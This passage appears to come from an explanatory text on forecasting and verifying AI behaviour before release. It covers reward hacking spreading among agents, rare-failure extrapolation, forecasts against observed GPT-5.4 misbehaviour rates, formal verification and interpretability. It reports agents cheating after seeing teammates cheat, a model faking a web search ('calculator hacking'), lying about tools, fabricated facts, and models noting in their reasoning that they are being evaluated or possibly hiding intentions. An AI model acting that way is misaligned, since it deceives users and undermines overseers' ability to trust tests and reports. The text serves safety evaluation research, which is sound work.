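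Other agents can influence an agent even more than instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' work, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

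In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If these rates stayed fixed, the overall cheating rate would be about 6% when a tenth of agents had a cheating neighbour and 23% when half did. Testing single agents does not show what share of them would have a cheating neighbour in a network.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Large deployments expose failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model passes all of 10,000 tests, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its failure rate, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

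Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a test set. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. For a specific piece of text, one can calculate p from the model's token probabilities even if the text would almost never appear in a sample. They then transform each value:

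ψ = −log(−log p)

The tail assumption is that, for large ψ, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line. Fitting this line to the highest values in the test predicts how high the largest p will be among many more queries. For a line with slope −a, the typical largest value among n queries satisfies

−log p ≈ C·n^(−1/a)

where C is a constant. Suppose the largest p is one in a billion among 100 queries and one in a million among 10,000. The exponent has gone from 9 to 6, a fall of one third for a hundredfold increase in queries. Another hundredfold increase should reduce it by a third again, to 4, so the worst of a million queries would produce the behaviour about once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

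The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the line stays straight beyond the data. A hidden cue could make the forecast wrong. If one query in a million contained a phrase that always triggered the behaviour, 10,000 test queries would probably include none, and the probabilities for the other queries might show no sign of it. The test does not rule out such a cue without the assumption that the line stays straight.

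Williams and colleagues suggest testing risky prompts more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for the difference. If risky prompts are 0.1% of real use and the model fails on 1% of them, they contribute 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Measuring rare failures this way takes far fewer tests, but the correction can't account for kinds of prompt that the testers left out.

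### Forecasts compared with real use

A developer can check a forecasting method by comparing its predictions with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then applied the same grader to real conversations after release.

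They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
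| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. A developer who would accept up to ten cases per 100,000 would have approved the model based on the forecast, but the true rate was more than three times that limit.

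Most forecasts were much closer, and across three releases the average error was a factor of 1.75. But all five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were off by more than a factor of two were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error.

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs a forecast in those cases, but doesn't know in advance which they will be.

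Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as in how tools behaved. They estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5×. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error. The rest comes from changes in what users ask, which are harder to anticipate.

This comparison doesn't check the grader. If the grader missed some kind of deception, it would miss it both before and after release, so the forecast would still look accurate. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, direct access by software developers, and conversations with attached files.

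They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies and found none. They assume that their audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they can be 95% confident that no new kind occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. This limit is useful for everyday faults but not for disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

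Forecasts get worse as the test conversations differ more from current use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. In the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, which are scarce in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

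A developer could use these records to widen future forecasts. If a new category were a random draw from the same population as GPT-5.4's 20, its forecast would have a less than 5% chance of missing by more than 21×. But new tools or a new kind of user could make the next release quite unlike the earlier ones.

Unlike simulated inputs, inputs in real use all come from the population the developer cares about. Monitoring real use can rule out functions that often fail under current conditions, but not those that fail only when a new tool or an unusual event arrives. It also detects failures only after they have happened.

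### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification proves a claim about a model's behavior on every input in a region, instead of testing a sample of them. The simplest method works through the network layer by layer and calculates the range of values each unit could take.

In a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Each unit's value can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the output is at most 2. That limit is correct but loose, because the two units are never positive together. Treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases gives the exact maximum of 1. In larger networks, each unit that might or might not be active can double the number of cases, so 40 such units could require about a trillion cases.

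For this reason, researchers have mostly verified behaviour close to a single input, in networks far smaller than leading language models. A typical result is that a classifier gives the same answer when any or all of a picture's pixels change by up to a small margin. For a grey picture of 20 by 20 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the pictures within a margin of 0.05 in each direction make up at most 0.1⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, of all possible pictures.

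But the guarantee has no exceptions within that region. It covers off-support inputs and cues that nobody thought to try, so it excludes every function that breaks the rule anywhere in the region. In the colour-and-shape case, a proof that the model answers 1 for all red objects would exclude the shape and AND rules without anyone needing to find a red square. The colour and OR rules would still be possible.

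Someone also has to express the rule mathematically, which is easy for "the label does not change" but not for "the answer does not mislead the user". As with smoothness, a label that never changes can still be wrong.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to find out how it reaches its answers. In principle, this can distinguish between functions that agree on every tested input. If they could show that shape has no influence on the output by any route through the network, they would exclude the shape, AND and OR rules without testing a mismatched object.

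Finding a feature that represents colour would not show that the model follows the colour rule, because AND and OR use colour too. Researchers learn more by changing the feature and observing the output. Suppose they give the model a red round object and alter its internal activity to represent blue. If the answer changes from 1 to 0, they can exclude the shape and OR rules. If they then restore the colour and change the shape to square, and the answer stays at 1, they can also exclude AND. These interventions replace tests on objects that the researchers don't have. They are reliable only if the altered activity matches what a real blue round object or red square would produce, which nobody can check without such an object.

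In large models the evidence is usually less complete. When Wang and colleagues weakened the "toxic persona" feature, misaligned answers became rarer, which shows that the feature contributed to them, but another mechanism could still produce similar answers in conditions they did not test. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects dependable good behaviour rather than a superficial habit or a response to the test. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that its tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

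Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, and this text is easier to read than internal activity. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning contained references to being in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Such a remark gives testers a specific reason to doubt that the model will behave in deployment as it did in that test.

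Reading the model's reasoning improves some measurements more than others. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error of their forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. For concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to compare what the model worked out with what it told the user, the error roughly tripled. But reasoning is also an output, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Finding no suspicious remarks therefore rules out a harmful function only if the function would have shown up in the written reasoning.
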